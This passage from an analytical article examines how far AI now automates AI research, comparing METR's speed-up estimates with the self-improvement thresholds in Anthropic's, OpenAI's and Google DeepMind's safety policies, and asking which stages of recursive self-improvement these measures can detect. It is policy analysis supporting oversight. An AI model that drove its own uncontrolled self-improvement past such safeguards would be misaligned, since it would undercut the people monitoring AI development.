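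That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the best public estimate therefore depends on METR's judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar but wider problem, which is that almost everything outsiders know about the automation of AI research comes from the patchy information that companies voluntarily release. Anthropic has since promised to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'.

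In late September, Chan and colleagues had judged that AI research was probably approaching the threshold for self-amplification but had not reached it. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who have inside knowledge of their companies. METR's result makes the judgement more plausible, but it measures the speed of progress, not the strength of the feedback.

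### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that names levels of AI-driven research at which they should take further precautions. OpenAI's levels below come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | Condition | What it tests |
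|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Acceleration |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Ability, judged by its effect on staff |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months | Ability or acceleration |
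| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Ability |

None of these levels is defined by the share of research that AI leads, so Claude could lead 26 percent or 60 percent of Anthropic's research without crossing any of them if progress did not speed up enough. The levels based on acceleration differ widely. A 1.9-fold speedup is close to Anthropic's threshold and arguably past Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold speedup.

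Tests of what AI systems can do and tests of how much they speed up research can give different warnings. A company that watched only for full automation could miss a large acceleration that came earlier, while people were still involved. METR made this criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May. Conversely, a model might be able to replace a whole research team while a shortage of computing power kept progress at its old pace.

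Acceleration also shows up late in model scores, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it. If a new model doubles the pace of research, the first evidence is its successor's score. By then, the company may have been using the new model in its research for months.

Anthropic's recent statements show how hard such a threshold is to apply. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, though Mowshowitz reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR agreed in its 5 November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

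Four days later, Anthropic stated in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The next day, in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two statements. Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

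Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR's figures may also explain why the question was so close. If AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times, Anthropic would be slightly short of a doubling but well within the margin of error. Relying on a forecast avoids the delay in the scores, but it makes the threshold depend on the company's own expectations.

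The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework calls mainly for stronger protection against model theft and a safety review before large-scale use inside the company. A few days before Anthropic's determination, McCandlish had promised that the company would soon describe new steps to strengthen its safety and security.

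Restrictions on a single model may do little to slow research as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85 percent of the decline. A rule meant to slow self-improvement would have to cover computing power as well as the model.

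### Which transition points the measures could detect

None of these measures tests *self-access*. The merged code shows that Claude can edit the programs that train its successors, but the companies' figures do not measure whether it has an accurate model of how it works. Even the speed test concerns a small AI rather than Claude itself.

*Crossover* is closer to what Anthropic's threshold measures, which is a doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. At crossover in Bostrom's equation, the system's own effort equals everyone else's, so progress is exactly twice as fast as it would be without the system.

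With diminishing returns (λ = 0.6), research moves only 1.5 times as fast when a system supplies half of the labour, and doubling the pace requires it to supply 68 percent. On that assumption, a speed-up of 1.7 would mean that AI was already supplying about 59 percent of the research labour at Anthropic and had passed crossover.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an index on which Claude leads only 26 percent of the work. The calculation attributes to AI all the progress that Anthropic would lose without it, but Anthropic would also lose nearly all its progress without its people. When each depends on the other, contributions measured this way add up to more than the whole, and "mainly from its own work" has no single meaning. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which suggests that Anthropic has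 not passed crossover in the stricter sense.

Detecting *self-amplification* requires knowing how much each gain in ability adds to the pace of research, which a single doubling can't show. The published estimates for Anthropic have risen from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then to 1.9, but they cover almost the same period with more models included, so they don't show that the pace is still rising. Repeated measurements over separate periods could, if they also accounted for new staff and computing power.

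*Open-ended self-improvement* would count as AL5 work in Anthropic's index and as full automation in Google DeepMind's policy. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it would work under human supervision, so reaching that goal would not be enough to qualify as open-ended self-improvement. Even a company whose research was entirely at AL5 would not have shown that its progress was open-ended, because its AI systems might do all the work without people and still run out of improvements.
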